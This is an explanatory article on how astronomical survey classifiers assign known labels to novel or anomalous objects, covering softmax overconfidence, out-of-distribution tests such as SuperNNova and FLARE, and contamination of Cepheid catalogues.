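# How astronomical classifiers mistake unknown phenomena for known ones, and how novelty is detected

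## How surveys measure and label objects that change in brightness

Sky surveys photograph the same regions of the sky repeatedly and record what has changed. Most of the changes come from stars that vary in brightness, exploding stars, the bright centres of some galaxies, and asteroids. There are far more changes than astronomers can examine one by one, so programs called classifiers sort them. A classifier learns from objects that astronomers have already identified and assigns each new object to one of a fixed list of classes, called its taxonomy. An object whose class is not on the list still gets one of the listed labels. An ordinary star behind a cloud of dust, or a flaw in the camera, may also get one. Novelty detection is the attempt to flag such objects before someone accepts the label.

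### Magnitudes, filters and light curves

Astronomers express brightness in magnitudes, a logarithmic scale on which fainter objects have larger numbers. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026), a study of asteroids in data from the Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, uses the conversion

m = 31.4 − 2.5 log₁₀(F),

where F is the flux, the amount of light that arrives from the source, in units called nanojanskys. If the flux drops by a factor of a hundred, the magnitude rises by five.

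A survey camera takes each image through a filter that passes one band of wavelengths. Rubin has six filters, named u, g, r, i, z and y, which run from the near ultraviolet to the near infrared. In a single visit, the telescope should detect sources as faint as magnitude 25.0 in g but only 22.1 in y, according to *Nearby Supernova Science in the Era of High Cadence, Deep Time Domain* (2026). An object's colour is the difference between its magnitudes in two filters, such as g − r, and a larger value means a redder object.

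A light curve is the brightness of an object measured repeatedly over time, usually through one or more filters. Light curves from surveys have many gaps. Rubin returns to most fields about every three days, and UW News' *Rubin Observatory begins landmark 10-year timelapse of night sky* (2026) reports a total of about 800 visits to each point over ten years, divided among six filters. The gaps matter little for a star whose variation repeats, because software can fold the measurements on trial periods until points from hundreds of cycles line up as a single cycle. A supernova happens only once, so the survey has no record of how its brightness changed between visits.

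### Alerts and spectra

Software finds changes by subtracting an earlier reference image of the same field, the template, from each new image and looking for light left over in the difference. The Zwicky Transient Facility (ZTF), a survey in California that began in 2018, issues an alert, an automatic notice of a change at a position on the sky, for every point that exceeds the background by more than five times the noise. Each alert contains the new measurement, three small images (new, template and difference) and the last 30 days of measurements at that position, according to *Anomaly detection in Fink. I. Discovery, follow-up, and classification of unusual sources* (2026). The alerts go to brokers, services that run classifiers on the stream and pass selected alerts to astronomers. Fink, one of these brokers, has processed more than 230 million ZTF alerts and classified over half of them,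 using either a learned model or a match with an existing catalogue.

ZTF sends up to about a million alerts a night, and Rubin should reach about ten million, according to *Photometric classification and out-of-taxonomy detection of ZTF transients with FLARE* (Sasli, Fontinele Nunes and colleagues, 2026). *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Prompt Processing System* (Findeisen, Lim and colleagues, 2026) also gives up to ten million for Rubin, while the observatory's press material gives up to seven million.

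Actual alert volumes have so far been much lower. Rubin Observatory counted 800,000 alerts on the first public night, 24 February 2026, but that night was part of a run of special "alert-intensive" observations that ended two days later, according to its *2026-02-27 Early Operations Update* (2026). The ten-year survey began at the end of June. *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* reports an unfiltered download of 3,789,349 alerts from eleven nights in July and October 2026, or about 344,000 a night. Missing templates are a likely reason for the low volumes, because without a template there is nothing to subtract from a new image. After a large extension in May 2026, Rubin Observatory's *Observations* page listed templates for 1,444 square degrees in the i filter and 53 in u, out of about 41,000 square degrees in the whole sky.

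A spectrum shows how an object's light is distributed by wavelength. Chemical elements absorb and emit light at known wavelengths, so astronomers can use a spectrum to work out what the object contains, how fast its material is moving and, if it is in another galaxy, roughly how far away it is. They classify a supernova as Type II if its spectrum has strong hydrogen lines, and as Type Ia if it has silicon absorption but no hydrogen. Spectra settle most classifications of transients, which are objects that appear or brighten for a limited time. For stars that vary periodically, the light curve remains the main evidence and the spectrum serves as a check. A spectrum needs a longer exposure or a larger telescope than an image because the light is divided among thousands of wavelengths, leaving little at each.

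Only a few thousand transients a year get a spectrum. Comparing that with a million alerts a night exaggerates the shortfall, because one object can set off dozens of alerts and most alerts come from variable stars and asteroids. ZTF's Bright Transient Survey, which aims to take spectra of everything that peaks brighter than magnitude 19, gives a fairer picture. Of its 20,547 objects, 12,916 have a spectroscopic type, including 81% of those brighter than 18.5 and 41% of the rest. Rubin's faintest detections in the r filter, at magnitude 24.7, are about 190 times fainter than that survey's limit. In *The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy*, Rehemtulla, Coughlin and colleagues (2025) expect that the vast majority of Rubin's transients will never get a spectrum, even with new instruments that observe many targets at once, which would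 leave those objects with only the label from their light curves.

### The classes

The classes below recur throughout the subject. A white dwarf, which appears in several rows, is the dense remnant of a star like the Sun.

| Class | What it is | Typical light curve |
|---|---|---|
| Cepheid | Pulsating giant star whose period reveals its luminosity, and so its distance | Repeats every 1 to 100 days or so, often with a fast rise and a slow fall |
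| RR Lyrae star | Older, less luminous pulsating star | Repeats in less than about a day |
| Eclipsing binary | Two stars in orbit that block each other's light as seen from Earth | Two dips per orbit, sometimes nearly equal |
| Spotted star | Star with dark magnetic patches that rotation carries in and out of view | A wave at the rotation period that changes shape as spots come and go |
| Type Ia supernova | Thermonuclear explosion of a white dwarf | Rises in under three weeks, fades over months, reaches a similar peak luminosity each time |
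| Core-collapse supernova | Explosion of a massive star: Type II if it still has its hydrogen, "stripped-envelope" if it has lost most or all of it | Varied; many Type II hold steady for weeks, while stripped-envelope ones resemble Type Ia |
| Superluminous supernova | Explosion many times more luminous than an ordinary supernova | Often broad and slow |
| Cataclysmic variable | White dwarf that draws gas from a companion star | Recurrent outbursts of days to weeks |
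| Nova | Thermonuclear outburst on the surface of such a white dwarf, which survives it | Fast rise, decline over weeks or months |
| Active galactic nucleus | Gas falling into the giant black hole at the centre of a galaxy | Irregular flickering over days to years |
| Tidal disruption event | Star torn apart by a giant black hole | A single blue flare, usually at a galaxy's centre, that fades slowly |

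Several of these definitions depend on luminosity, which no telescope measures directly. It follows from the apparent brightness only with the help of the distance:

m − M = 5 log₁₀(d / 10 pc) + A

Here m is the apparent magnitude, which the telescope records, and M is the absolute magnitude, which the object would have at a distance of 10 parsecs with no dust in the way. d is the distance in parsecs (pc), each equal to 3.26 light-years, and A is the extinction, which is how many magnitudes dust along the path dims the light.

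Astronomers use the relation to find d for a Cepheid. They get M from its period, measure m with a telescope, and estimate A, the dimming by dust. A Cepheid with M = −4 and m = 16 is 100,000 parsecs away if there is no dust, and 63,000 if dust dims it by one magnitude. If the star is not a Cepheid and its M is actually +1, then with no dust it is 10,000 parsecs away, and the distance calculated from the wrong label is ten times too large.

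For a superluminous supernova, Sasli and colleagues reverse the calculation. They estimate the distance d from the colours of the host galaxy and use it to compute an approximate absolute magnitude M, leaving out the dust term.

### Training a classifier

Classifiers are trained on objects whose class is already known. FLARE, which Sasli and colleagues built for ZTF, was trained on 10,497 transients with spectra, in six classes of very unequal size: 7,159 Type Ia supernovae, 2,559 core-collapse supernovae, 304 cataclysmic variables, 251 active galactic nuclei, 156 superluminous supernovae and 68 tidal disruption events.

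Light curves have different dates and gaps, but a learning algorithm needs every object in the same numerical form. One solution is to compute features, which are summary numbers such as period, amplitude and colour. FLARE computes 160 features from each light curve, including statistics for each filter, the parameters of a smooth rise-and-fall curve fitted to the data, and the change of colour with time. Its algorithm, gradient-boosted trees, builds a long sequence of small decision trees, each correcting part of the error left by the earlier ones. The alternative is to give a neural network the measured series itself. Sasli and colleagues, for example, interpolated the g and r measurements onto 64 evenly spaced points over 100 days and rescaled each object, so this part of the network's input contained the light curve's shape but not its brightness. Classifiers can also use images. ALeRCE,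 a broker in Chile, runs one classifier on small images for a quick answer and another on the light curve for a more detailed one. *The Automatic Learning for the Rapid Classification of Events (ALeRCE) Alert Broker* (Förster, Cabrera-Vives and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of the light-curve classifier with 15 classes.

In each case, training adjusts the model to match the known labels as closely as possible, and the builders then test it on objects they left out of training. The finished classifier gives each class a score, and a formula called softmax commonly turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one.

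Some defining features of a class, such as whether a flare is at the centre of its galaxy, are not in the light curve. When Sasli and colleagues added data on the host galaxy, FLARE's F₁ score rose from 0.58 to 0.75 for tidal disruption events and from 0.73 to 0.85 for active galactic nuclei. F₁ combines purity, the share of objects given a label that belong to that class, with completeness, the share of the class's members that get the label. A perfect classifier has an F₁ of 1.

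The objects with settled labels are also not a representative sample of the sky. Labels that depend on spectra favour bright objects, as Förster and colleagues point out. The Bright Transient Survey was looking for events outside the Milky Way, so the cataclysmic variables in FLARE's training set are the ones that most resembled supernovae. Such a difference between the training data and the data a classifier is later used on is called a distribution shift, and it can cause errors even when the classifier's list of classes is complete.

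### Four ways to a wrong label

A classifier can label another kind of object a Type Ia supernova, or fail to recognize a real one. The remedy depends on what caused the error.

An object may belong to a class that the taxonomy lacks. FLARE has no class for AT 2018cow, the prototype of a group of fast, blue and still poorly understood transients, so it can only assign the object to one of its six classes, none of which fits. In this report, an object is novel if the classifier's taxonomy has no class for it. Ordinary novae, which astronomers have known for centuries, are novel to FLARE because its builders left them out. More data on a novel object will not produce the right label until someone adds the class.

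The light from a known kind of object can also be altered on its way to the telescope. The gravity of a galaxy in front of a supernova can act as a lens and magnify it. This lowers the apparent magnitude m but leaves the distance d unchanged, so anyone who applies the distance relation without knowing about the lens will compute too high a luminosity. A tenfold magnification lowers m by 2.5, enough to make a Type Ia supernova look superluminous. Dust dims an object and also reddens it, because it blocks more blue light than red. In both cases the correct class is already on the list of known classes, and identifying it requires recognising the lens or dust and correcting for its effect.

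Some detections do not correspond to a real object. A slight misalignment between the new image and the template can leave a residue that looks like a source. A cosmic ray that hits the detector can also look like a source. Such artefacts may outnumber real sources ten to one among raw detections, according to a draft description of the alert system by Rubin Observatory (2026). Surveys remove most of them with "real-bogus" filters, which are classifiers trained only to separate real sources from artefacts. The remaining artefacts reach the classifiers that label stars and supernovae.

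New kinds, altered objects and artefacts all count as out-of-distribution objects, meaning that they differ from the classifier's training data in kind or in how the telescope observed them. The remaining case is confusion between two trained classes, which involves nothing unusual. When Sasli and colleagues gave stripped-envelope supernovae their own class, it reached an F₁ of only 0.32 because the classifier divided them almost evenly between Type Ia and Type II. These were ordinary, correctly labelled supernovae, but observations in two filters at ZTF's cadence do not record the spectral lines that distinguish them. Spotted stars and eclipsing binaries that catalogues list as Cepheids are often errors of this sort. Even a perfect novelty detector would not flag any of these objects, because none is new. Classifying them correctly requires better measurements or a spectrum.

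## How a fixed list of classes turns an unknown object into a known one

Suppose a classifier sorts periodic stars into three classes: Cepheid, RR Lyrae star and eclipsing binary. From each light curve it computes a raw score for every class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax formula then converts the logits into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

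Here z_k is the logit of class k, and the sum runs over all the classes on the list. The class with the highest probability becomes the label.

### Two stars with the same probabilities

Two stars go through this classifier and come out with very different logits.

| | Cepheid | RR Lyrae star | Eclipsing binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of star A | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Logits of star B | 1 | −4 | −5 |
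| Probabilities of both stars | 99.1% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

To see why the probabilities agree, divide the top and bottom of the formula by the exponential of the Cepheid logit. For either star, the probability of "Cepheid" is then

1 / (1 + e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶) = 1 / 1.0092 = 0.991.

Only the differences between logits remain, and both stars have a Cepheid logit 5 above the second and 6 above the third. Star A scored high as a Cepheid. Star B scored poorly on everything and least poorly as a Cepheid, which is what one might expect of an object that belongs to none of the three classes. Anyone who sees only the probabilities cannot tell the two apart, and a rule that rejects labels below 95% would accept both. (The energy score, a novelty measure discussed later, uses the logits before softmax for this reason.)

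The probabilities must also sum to one, so a classifier with three classes cannot give all three a low probability, because at least one must get a third or more.

### What training leaves open

Training adjusts the model to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible. The loss is usually the sum of −log p over the labelled objects, where p is the probability the model gives to each object's true class. A Cepheid adds only 0.009 to the loss if the model gives "Cepheid" a probability of 99.1%, but about 5 if the model gives it 0.7%. Correcting such mistakes among the known classes therefore greatly reduces the loss.

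A kind of object that is missing from the training set adds nothing to the training loss. If the set contains no novae, two models with the same outputs for every training object have the same loss, even if one is unsure about every nova and the other is 99% certain that each is a Type Ia supernova. The label a nova receives is a side effect of boundaries learned for separating other kinds of object.

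The loss does not determine the overall level of the logits either, because adding the same number to all of an object's logits leaves its probabilities unchanged. Star B's low scores are therefore only a hint that something is wrong.

Sasli and colleagues added an extra class with no training objects to FLARE's list. They explain that every training object belongs to some other class, so each one pushes the empty class's score down. Its probability can rise only where all the known classes also score low. This works if the unknown objects fall in such a region. In their tests, the empty class picked out most of the tidal disruption events hidden from training, but few novae.

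### Beyond the training data

How a model handles an object unlike anything in its training set depends on the model's design. *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling* (Dey, LeVine and colleagues, 2022) compares the two most common designs.

A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether the period is longer than 40 days, that divide the space of possible features into boxes. A random forest averages many trees, and each tree's probability for a class is the share of training objects in the box that belong to that class. The boxes at the edge of the data extend outward without limit. If the box for periods above 40 days holds 98 Cepheids and 2 eclipsing binaries, the tree gives "Cepheid" a probability of 98% at a period of 45 days, and the same probability at 4,000 days, where no Cepheid exists. FLARE's boosted trees add up scores instead of averaging shares, but each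 tree's contribution also stops changing beyond its last threshold, so the model's confidence far from the training data stays the same as it was near the edge.

Many neural networks are built from units called ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network also divides the input space into regions, as Dey and colleagues describe, but within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. In the outermost regions these functions continue indefinitely. Suppose the Cepheid logit there is 0.05P and the eclipsing-binary logit is 0.02P, where P is the period in days, and ignore the third class. At 50 days the difference is 1.5, and softmax gives "Cepheid" a probability of 82%. At 200 days the difference is 6 and the probability rises to 99.8%, even though the star is now less like anything the network was trained on.

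Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence tends to 100% as almost any input is multiplied by a larger and larger factor. The network divides the input space into a finite number of convex regions and is linear in each, so the scaled input eventually enters one region and stays there. In that region, the logit with the steepest slope exceeds the others by an amount that grows without limit. The proof requires that no two classes have identical slopes in that region, which is a weak condition for a normally trained network.

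The result also requires inputs that can grow without bound, but image pixels have a fixed range of values. Hein and colleagues therefore tested the effect on four networks trained on small images. They multiplied the pixel values of random-noise images by an increasing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence in some class. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits and 28.1 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the resulting images had pixel values outside the permitted range, but after the researchers forced them back into it, each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images.

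Ordinary pictures of unfamiliar things had a milder effect. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles had a mean confidence of 95% on new pictures of those ten kinds, 80% on house numbers and 74% on classrooms. The last two figures are still far above the 10% that an even split across the ten classes would give.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found many cases in which confidence falls. They trained networks on eight datasets of images and text and tested them on data that differed from the training set to varying degrees. As the difference grew, the predictions moved closer to a single constant answer, usually the class proportions in the training set. This seems to happen because unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals in a network's later layers, so the output depends mostly on the constants added at each layer.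 In the networks they examined, these constants alone gave roughly the training proportions.

The theorem covers inputs that become larger, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly used inputs of ordinary size with unfamiliar content, such as rotated digits, noisy photographs and sketches. They also report exceptions, including images altered to fool a network, and say that they cannot yet predict exactly when the pattern will hold.

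Reverting to the class proportions of the training set when an object is unfamiliar would only partly protect an astronomical classifier from error. Type Ia supernovae make up 68% of FLARE's training objects, so a network trained on the same sample without reweighting would still give an object it could not identify a 68% probability of being Type Ia.

### Fake light curves in SuperNNova

Möller and de Boissière (2019) ran an early test on light curves with SuperNNova, a recurrent neural network that reads a light curve one night at a time and updates an internal summary. They trained it on simulated supernovae as the Dark Energy Survey would observe them, in four filters, with equal numbers in each class. On complete simulated light curves, it separated Type Ia supernovae from the rest with about 97% accuracy. The theorem on ReLU networks does not apply to SuperNNova, because its recurrent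 layers keep their outputs within fixed limits.

They then gave it four sets of light curves that no supernova should produce. The first set contained supernova light curves reversed in time, and the second contained supernova light curves with the measurements in random order. The third contained random brightnesses and the fourth a sinusoidal signal, both with the dates and brightness range of normal supernovae.

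The test used two versions of the network designed to estimate uncertainty. Both make fifty predictions for each light curve, each with slightly different weights. One version, MC dropout, switches off a random part of the network each time. The other, Bayes by Backprop, learns a range of values for each weight and draws one each time. If the answer depends heavily on the weights, the fifty predictions should disagree.

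When the only choices were "Type Ia" and "core-collapse", the MC dropout version classified 4.8% of the reversed light curves, 4.1% of the shuffled ones and 5.9% of the sinusoids as Type Ia. The Bayes by Backprop version did so for less than 3% of each set. Some of these errors are understandable, since the light curve of a faint, noisy supernova looks much the same when reversed.

This is a good result for someone who wants a clean sample of Type Ia supernovae. But the network classified the other 94% or more of the sinusoids as core-collapse supernovae, because that was the only other class. When Möller and de Boissière gave the network three or seven classes, it assigned most of the fakes to Type II or its subtypes (IIn, IIP, and one of two simulated varieties of IIL). A Type II sample selected by this network would therefore have included the objects kept out of the Type Ia sample.

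They also measured the entropy of the predictions, which is low when nearly all the probability is on one class and high when it is spread across several. It is 0.06 for the two stars in the table above and would be 1.10 for an even split among three classes. Unfamiliar light curves should have higher entropy than real supernovae. In the two-class test, random and reversed light curves did, with both versions of the network. Sinusoidal and shuffled light curves had lower entropy than real supernovae in the MC dropout version, so its predictions were on average more confident for these fakes than for real supernovae. Some sets of fakes also had lower entropy in the tests with three and seven classes, although the fakes there included many more light curves for which no class reached even a modest probability.

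To find out why, the researchers trained similar networks on handwritten digits and showed them random images. With MC dropout, a simple network correctly gave every digit a low probability, but a recurrent network gave a single digit a high probability. The researchers suspect that supernova data make this problem worse, because the brightnesses span several orders of magnitude and some effect of that range remains after rescaling. Kang and colleagues later described the opposite behavior, in which a network's predictions drift toward the class proportions in its training data. With equal numbers in each class, such a network would have divided the probability evenly.

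According to the introduction of the SuperNNova paper, the network does not classify unfamiliar objects with high confidence. The entropy results support this for some of the fake objects and contradict it for others. It is also hard to know how well fakes such as sine waves and shuffled supernovae represent a new kind of explosion.

### Real novae in FLARE

The FLARE study of October 2026 used real objects. Its six classes contained 10,497 transients, and Sasli and colleagues set aside another 53 objects from families absent from the classifier's training data. These were 37 classical novae, six outbursts of luminous blue variables (unstable massive stars), four luminous red novae (probably from merging stars), three intermediate-luminosity red transients, two calcium-rich transients and AT 2018cow. All had spectra and at least eight ZTF detections within 100 days.

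FLARE classified 12 of the 37 novae (32%) as cataclysmic variables and spread the rest over several other classes. The median probability it assigned to the cataclysmic variable class was 0.14 across all 37 novae, compared with 0.99 for real cataclysmic variables of similar brightness and duration.

Those 12 labels are wrong only if the list separates novae from cataclysmic variables. Novae occur in cataclysmic variables, so the label is right about the kind of star system but wrong about the event. Sasli and colleagues considered merging the two classes and kept them separate because their light curves differ too much. However, they counted 176 peculiar supernovae as members of the ordinary classes, because treating them as novel would have penalised the classifier for correct labels.

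The figure of 0.14 shows that FLARE seldom mistook a nova for a typical cataclysmic variable, but the remaining probability could still have gone to one wrong class. FLARE classified one nova as a Type Ia supernova, but gave that label a lower probability than at least nine in ten real Type Ia supernovae receive, so comparing the nova with them would have cast doubt on the label. The same was true of AT 2018cow, which exploded in another galaxy, although FLARE's first choice for it was "cataclysmic variable", a class of stars in the Milky Way.

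Other unknown objects do get confident labels. When Sasli and colleagues trained the classifier without cataclysmic variables and then tested it on them, it confidently assigned them to the remaining classes, even though their combinations of features were unusual. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) found a similar problem in images of galaxies. They trained a network on nine shapes, which it recognised with 97% accuracy, and tested it on about 15,000 galaxies of four other kinds, including mergers and irregular galaxies. The entropy was slightly higher on average for the unfamiliar kinds, but the values for familiar and unfamiliar galaxies overlapped too much for entropy alone to separate them reliably.

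An unknown object therefore does not always receive a confident label. The classifier's confidence depends largely on where the object's features fall relative to the boundaries between the known classes. If they fall well inside the region of one class, the confidence will be high, and the probabilities will show no sign of a mistake. The digit network of Hein and colleagues fits this pattern, with a mean confidence of 82% on handwritten letters, which resemble digits, and 49% on grey photographs, which do not. If the features lie near a boundary, or if some point to one class and some to another, the probability will be divided between classes. Outside the range of the training data, confidence also depends on the model's design, because it stays constant in trees but may rise or fall in networks.

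The choice of measurements can move an object from one of these situations to another. Novae in the Milky Way, like cataclysmic variables, have no host galaxy, but their light curves differ from those of cataclysmic variables. A classifier that receives only the light curve cannot detect this combination. When Sasli and colleagues added host-galaxy data, the same novae became considerably easier to flag.

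## Stars wrongly labelled as Cepheids

Astronomers have checked several published lists of Cepheids star by star, so they know the error rates for this class better than for most. Cepheids are hard to classify partly because the name covers three kinds of pulsating star. Classical Cepheids are young, luminous giants, 3 to 11 times as massive as the Sun, that lie mostly in the disc of the Milky Way. Type II Cepheids are more than ten billion years old, have little more than half the Sun's mass and are much fainter. Anomalous Cepheids fall between the two in brightness. *Gaia DR3* (Ripepi, Clementini and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate relation between period and luminosity for each kind, so a real Cepheid can still get a wrong distance if it is assigned to the wrong kind.

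### How astronomers recognise a Cepheid

*OGLE Collection of Galactic Cepheids* (Udalski, Soszyński and colleagues, 2018) describes a search for Cepheids with OGLE, a survey that a Warsaw University team runs on a 1.3-metre telescope in Chile. The team started with 1,794,420 objects that seemed to vary in brightness and ended with 1,680 Cepheids, fewer than one in a thousand.

Two programs searched for each object's period, because nightly measurements often fit more than one period. A ground-based telescope tends to observe a given star at about the same time each night. A star that pulsates every 0.6 days completes 1.67 cycles from one night to the next, but the measurements look the same as if it had completed only 0.67 of a cycle, which would mean a period of 1.5 days. A program can therefore assign an RR Lyrae star the period of a short-period Cepheid. If the two programs disagreed,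 an astronomer examined the light curve and chose a period.

The team then described the shape of each folded light curve by fitting a sum of five waves:

m(t) = m₀ + Σ A_k cos(2πkt/P + φ_k), with k from 1 to 5

Here P is the period, and A_k and φ_k are the amplitude and phase of each wave. Two combinations carry much of the information:

R₂₁ = A₂ / A₁ and φ₂₁ = φ₂ − 2φ₁

R₂₁ is the strength of the second wave relative to the first, and is zero for a pure sine wave. φ₂₁ depends on how the two waves line up, so it distinguishes a fast rise and slow fall from a slow rise and fast fall. R₃₁ and φ₃₁ compare the third wave with the first in the same way. Each kind of Cepheid follows its own sequences when these numbers are plotted against period. OGLE had already measured the sequences from thousands of Cepheids in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy.

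The shape of the light curve is most useful for identifying Cepheids that pulsate in the fundamental mode, in which all layers swell and shrink together. Their light curves rise steeply and decline more slowly, and at periods of 5 to 23 days they also have a bump whose place in the cycle depends on the period. Other Cepheids pulsate in the first overtone, with inner and outer layers moving in opposite directions. Their light curves are smoother and have about half the amplitude (Pietrukowicz, Soszyński and Udalski 2021, *Classical Cepheids in the Milky Way*). At periods of two to three days these curves can be almost sinusoidal, which makes them hard to distinguish by shape from those of other variable stars.

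A colour-magnitude diagram, which plots the brightness of stars against their colour, gives a separate test. Most stars in a field are fusing hydrogen in their cores and lie along a strip called the main sequence. A Cepheid is a giant that has left this stage, so Udalski and colleagues rejected any candidate on the main sequence, even if its light curve was convincing. The test is straightforward in the Magellanic Cloud, where all the stars are at about the same distance. In the disc of the Milky Way, differences in distance and dust spread the stars across the diagram, so the test removes fewer false candidates.

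Three astronomers finally looked at every surviving light curve and dropped the candidates they doubted.

### How binaries and spotted stars pass the tests

A contact binary is a pair of stars that orbit so closely that they touch. Its brightness changes smoothly, and if the two dips in each orbit are nearly equal, a period search may return half the true period. A binary with an orbit of 1.4 days then seems to pulsate every 0.7 days. Its folded light curve has one rounded minimum per cycle, like that of a first-overtone Cepheid.

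Ripepi and colleagues, who compiled a Cepheid catalogue from the European satellite Gaia, therefore also folded the light curves on twice the period. In a binary, alternate minima, which this folding shows separately, often have slightly different depths. Suppose the depths differ by 0.02 magnitudes, each measurement has an error of 0.02 magnitudes, and a fifth of the measurements fall in each minimum. With 30 measurements, the difference is only 1.7 times its uncertainty, and an astronomer could easily miss it, but with 150 measurements it is 3.9 times its uncertainty.

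Colour also helps distinguish Cepheids from contact binaries. A pulsating star changes temperature as well as size, so its brightness varies more in blue light than in red. The two stars of a contact binary usually have similar temperatures, so the dips are about equally deep in both colours. In one of their filters for new candidates, Ripepi and colleagues required the amplitude in Gaia's blue band to be 1.3 to 2.0 times that in its red band.

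Folding a light curve does not distinguish a spotted star from a Cepheid, because the spotted star's rotation gives it a real period, and its light curve may keep the same shape for a whole observing season before the spots change. But classical Cepheids repeat very steadily. Pietrukowicz and colleagues know of only a few in the Milky Way with clear changes in amplitude or phase, including Polaris. To separate spotted stars from Cepheids, the OGLE team observed the stars on its preliminary list of Cepheids for another season before publishing the final list.

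The team had made this error itself in a 2013 OGLE pilot study, which listed 20 classical Cepheids and six candidates for type II Cepheids. The survey observed the same fields again about a decade after the original measurements. The light curves of all six type II candidates had changed shape, as had that of one of the 19 classical Cepheids covered by the new images. Udalski and colleagues concluded that all seven were probably spotted stars and withdrew them. Specialists in variable stars had selected these objects, but the changes in the light curves became visible only in the later data.

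### Checks of three catalogues against OGLE

Udalski and colleagues also used OGLE's light curves to check Cepheids listed in three catalogues from 2018. The catalogues were based on data from ASAS-SN, a network of small telescopes that searches the whole sky for supernovae; Gaia DR2, the second data release from the Gaia satellite; and WISE, an infrared satellite.

| Catalogue | Stars OGLE could check | Genuine Cepheids | Purity | Learned classifier |
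|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAS-SN | 56 | 51 | 91% | Yes |
| Gaia DR2 | 344 | 231 | 67% | Yes |
| WISE | 434 | 244 | 56% | None mentioned by Udalski and colleagues |

For WISE, Udalski and colleagues describe only an analysis of individual infrared light curves, so that result is not evidence about learned classifiers. ASAS-SN observed relatively bright stars many times, which makes them easier to classify, while Gaia had few measurements of many stars by the time of DR2. The table therefore doesn't show that ASAS-SN had a better algorithm than Gaia. The ASAS-SN sample is also small, with 5 errors among 56 stars, so the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 4% and 19%.

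Of the 113 stars that Gaia had wrongly labelled as Cepheids, 32% were eclipsing binaries and 22% were spotted stars. The others included cool giants that vary over long periods and objects that did not vary. The purity of 67% applies only to the disc and central bulge of the Milky Way. Most of the 9,575 Cepheids in DR2 are in the Magellanic Clouds, and OGLE had already listed nearly all of those, so the purity of the whole catalogue was much higher.

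Cepheids are so rare that even a very accurate classifier can produce an impure list. Suppose a classifier recognised all 1,680 Cepheids among OGLE's 1,794,420 candidates and wrongly accepted only 0.1% of the rest. Its list would include about 1,793 false Cepheids and be 48% pure. To reach 98% purity, it would have to accept no more than about one in 50,000 of the non-Cepheids. High accuracy on a test set with similar numbers of each class is therefore a poor guide to the purity of the resulting catalogue.

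A quarter of WISE's genuine Cepheids also had wrong periods, off by up to several percent. An error of 1% in a five-day period puts measurements half a cycle out of place after 250 days, which blurs or distorts the folded light curve. Udalski and colleagues suspect that the errors came from the satellite's unusual observing pattern, which bunches its measurements together.

Infrared surveys can find Cepheids behind dust that blocks visible light, but the same dust makes their candidates hard to check. Two near-infrared surveys, one of them the VVV survey of the Milky Way, had reported several tens of classical Cepheids in obscured parts of the bulge. OGLE could identify only two of them in its own images. One was a Cepheid, and the other showed no regular variation even though the measurements were reasonably good. Pietrukowicz and colleagues later compiled a list of classical Cepheids that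 included only stars confirmed in visible light. It credits 21 to VVV, which had produced 689 candidates by then. The other 668 were not necessarily mislabelled, because dust hides many of them from optical telescopes and other surveys may have received the credit for some.

An unrelated search in the bulge did worse than any of the three large catalogues. A team led by Kains had reported 11 new Cepheids and 88 candidates. Udalski and colleagues found 95 of these stars in OGLE's data and confirmed none of them as Cepheids. Most varied periodically but looked like spotted stars, eclipsing binaries or binaries whose stars are stretched by each other's gravity.

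Most of the contaminants in these checks are known kinds of star, so a novelty detector will not necessarily catch them. It may be unable to distinguish some of them from Cepheids, because the light curve of a contact binary, folded on half its true period, closely resembles that of a first-overtone Cepheid. More seasons of observations, a correct period or an independent distance would do more to reveal the error.

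### The third Gaia catalogue

Ripepi and colleagues estimate that 1–2% of the Cepheids listed in Gaia's third data release (DR3) are other kinds of object. They had 34 months of observations, compared with 22 for DR2, and put the candidates through a long series of filters.

A general classifier supplied about a million candidates. The team accepted candidates with low probabilities to avoid losing real Cepheids. It set aside stars that earlier catalogues listed as Cepheids and removed candidates with poorly fitted light curves. This left about 667,000 new candidates outside the four neighbouring galaxies that it treated separately. Limits on brightness, period, amplitude and number of measurements reduced these to 166,000.

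The team then trained a second classifier, using gradient-boosted trees, on about 4,100 Cepheids and 2,250 stars of other kinds. It grouped eclipsing binaries, RR Lyrae stars and other known contaminants into a single class called "OTHER". The team checked samples of light curves and found no reliable Cepheids with a Cepheid probability below 90%, so it kept only the 10,273 candidates above that threshold. Amplitude tests left 7,349 to inspect by eye.

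Astronomers inspected about 20,100 stars, including the known Cepheids that still needed checking and the candidates in other galaxies. The final catalogue contains 15,006 Cepheids. The team also changed the automatic label of 1,160 stars, usually from one kind of Cepheid or mode of pulsation to another.

During the inspection, the astronomers could compare each star's luminosity with that expected for its period. Gaia measures parallax, the small shift in a star's apparent position as Earth moves around the Sun. Nearer stars shift more, so parallax gives a distance that does not depend on the star's label. To reduce the effect of dust, the team used a combination of Gaia's magnitudes:

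W = G − 1.90 (G_BP − G_RP)

G covers a broad range of visible light, while G_BP and G_RP cover its blue and red parts. Dust increases both G and the colour G_BP − G_RP, so subtracting a suitable multiple of the colour from G gives a magnitude, W, that is largely unaffected by dust. A star's parallax and W together show whether it is as bright as a Cepheid of the same period. A contact binary whose light curve resembles a Cepheid's is usually much too faint. The test is weak for distant stars, because their parallaxes are smaller than or comparable to the measurement errors.

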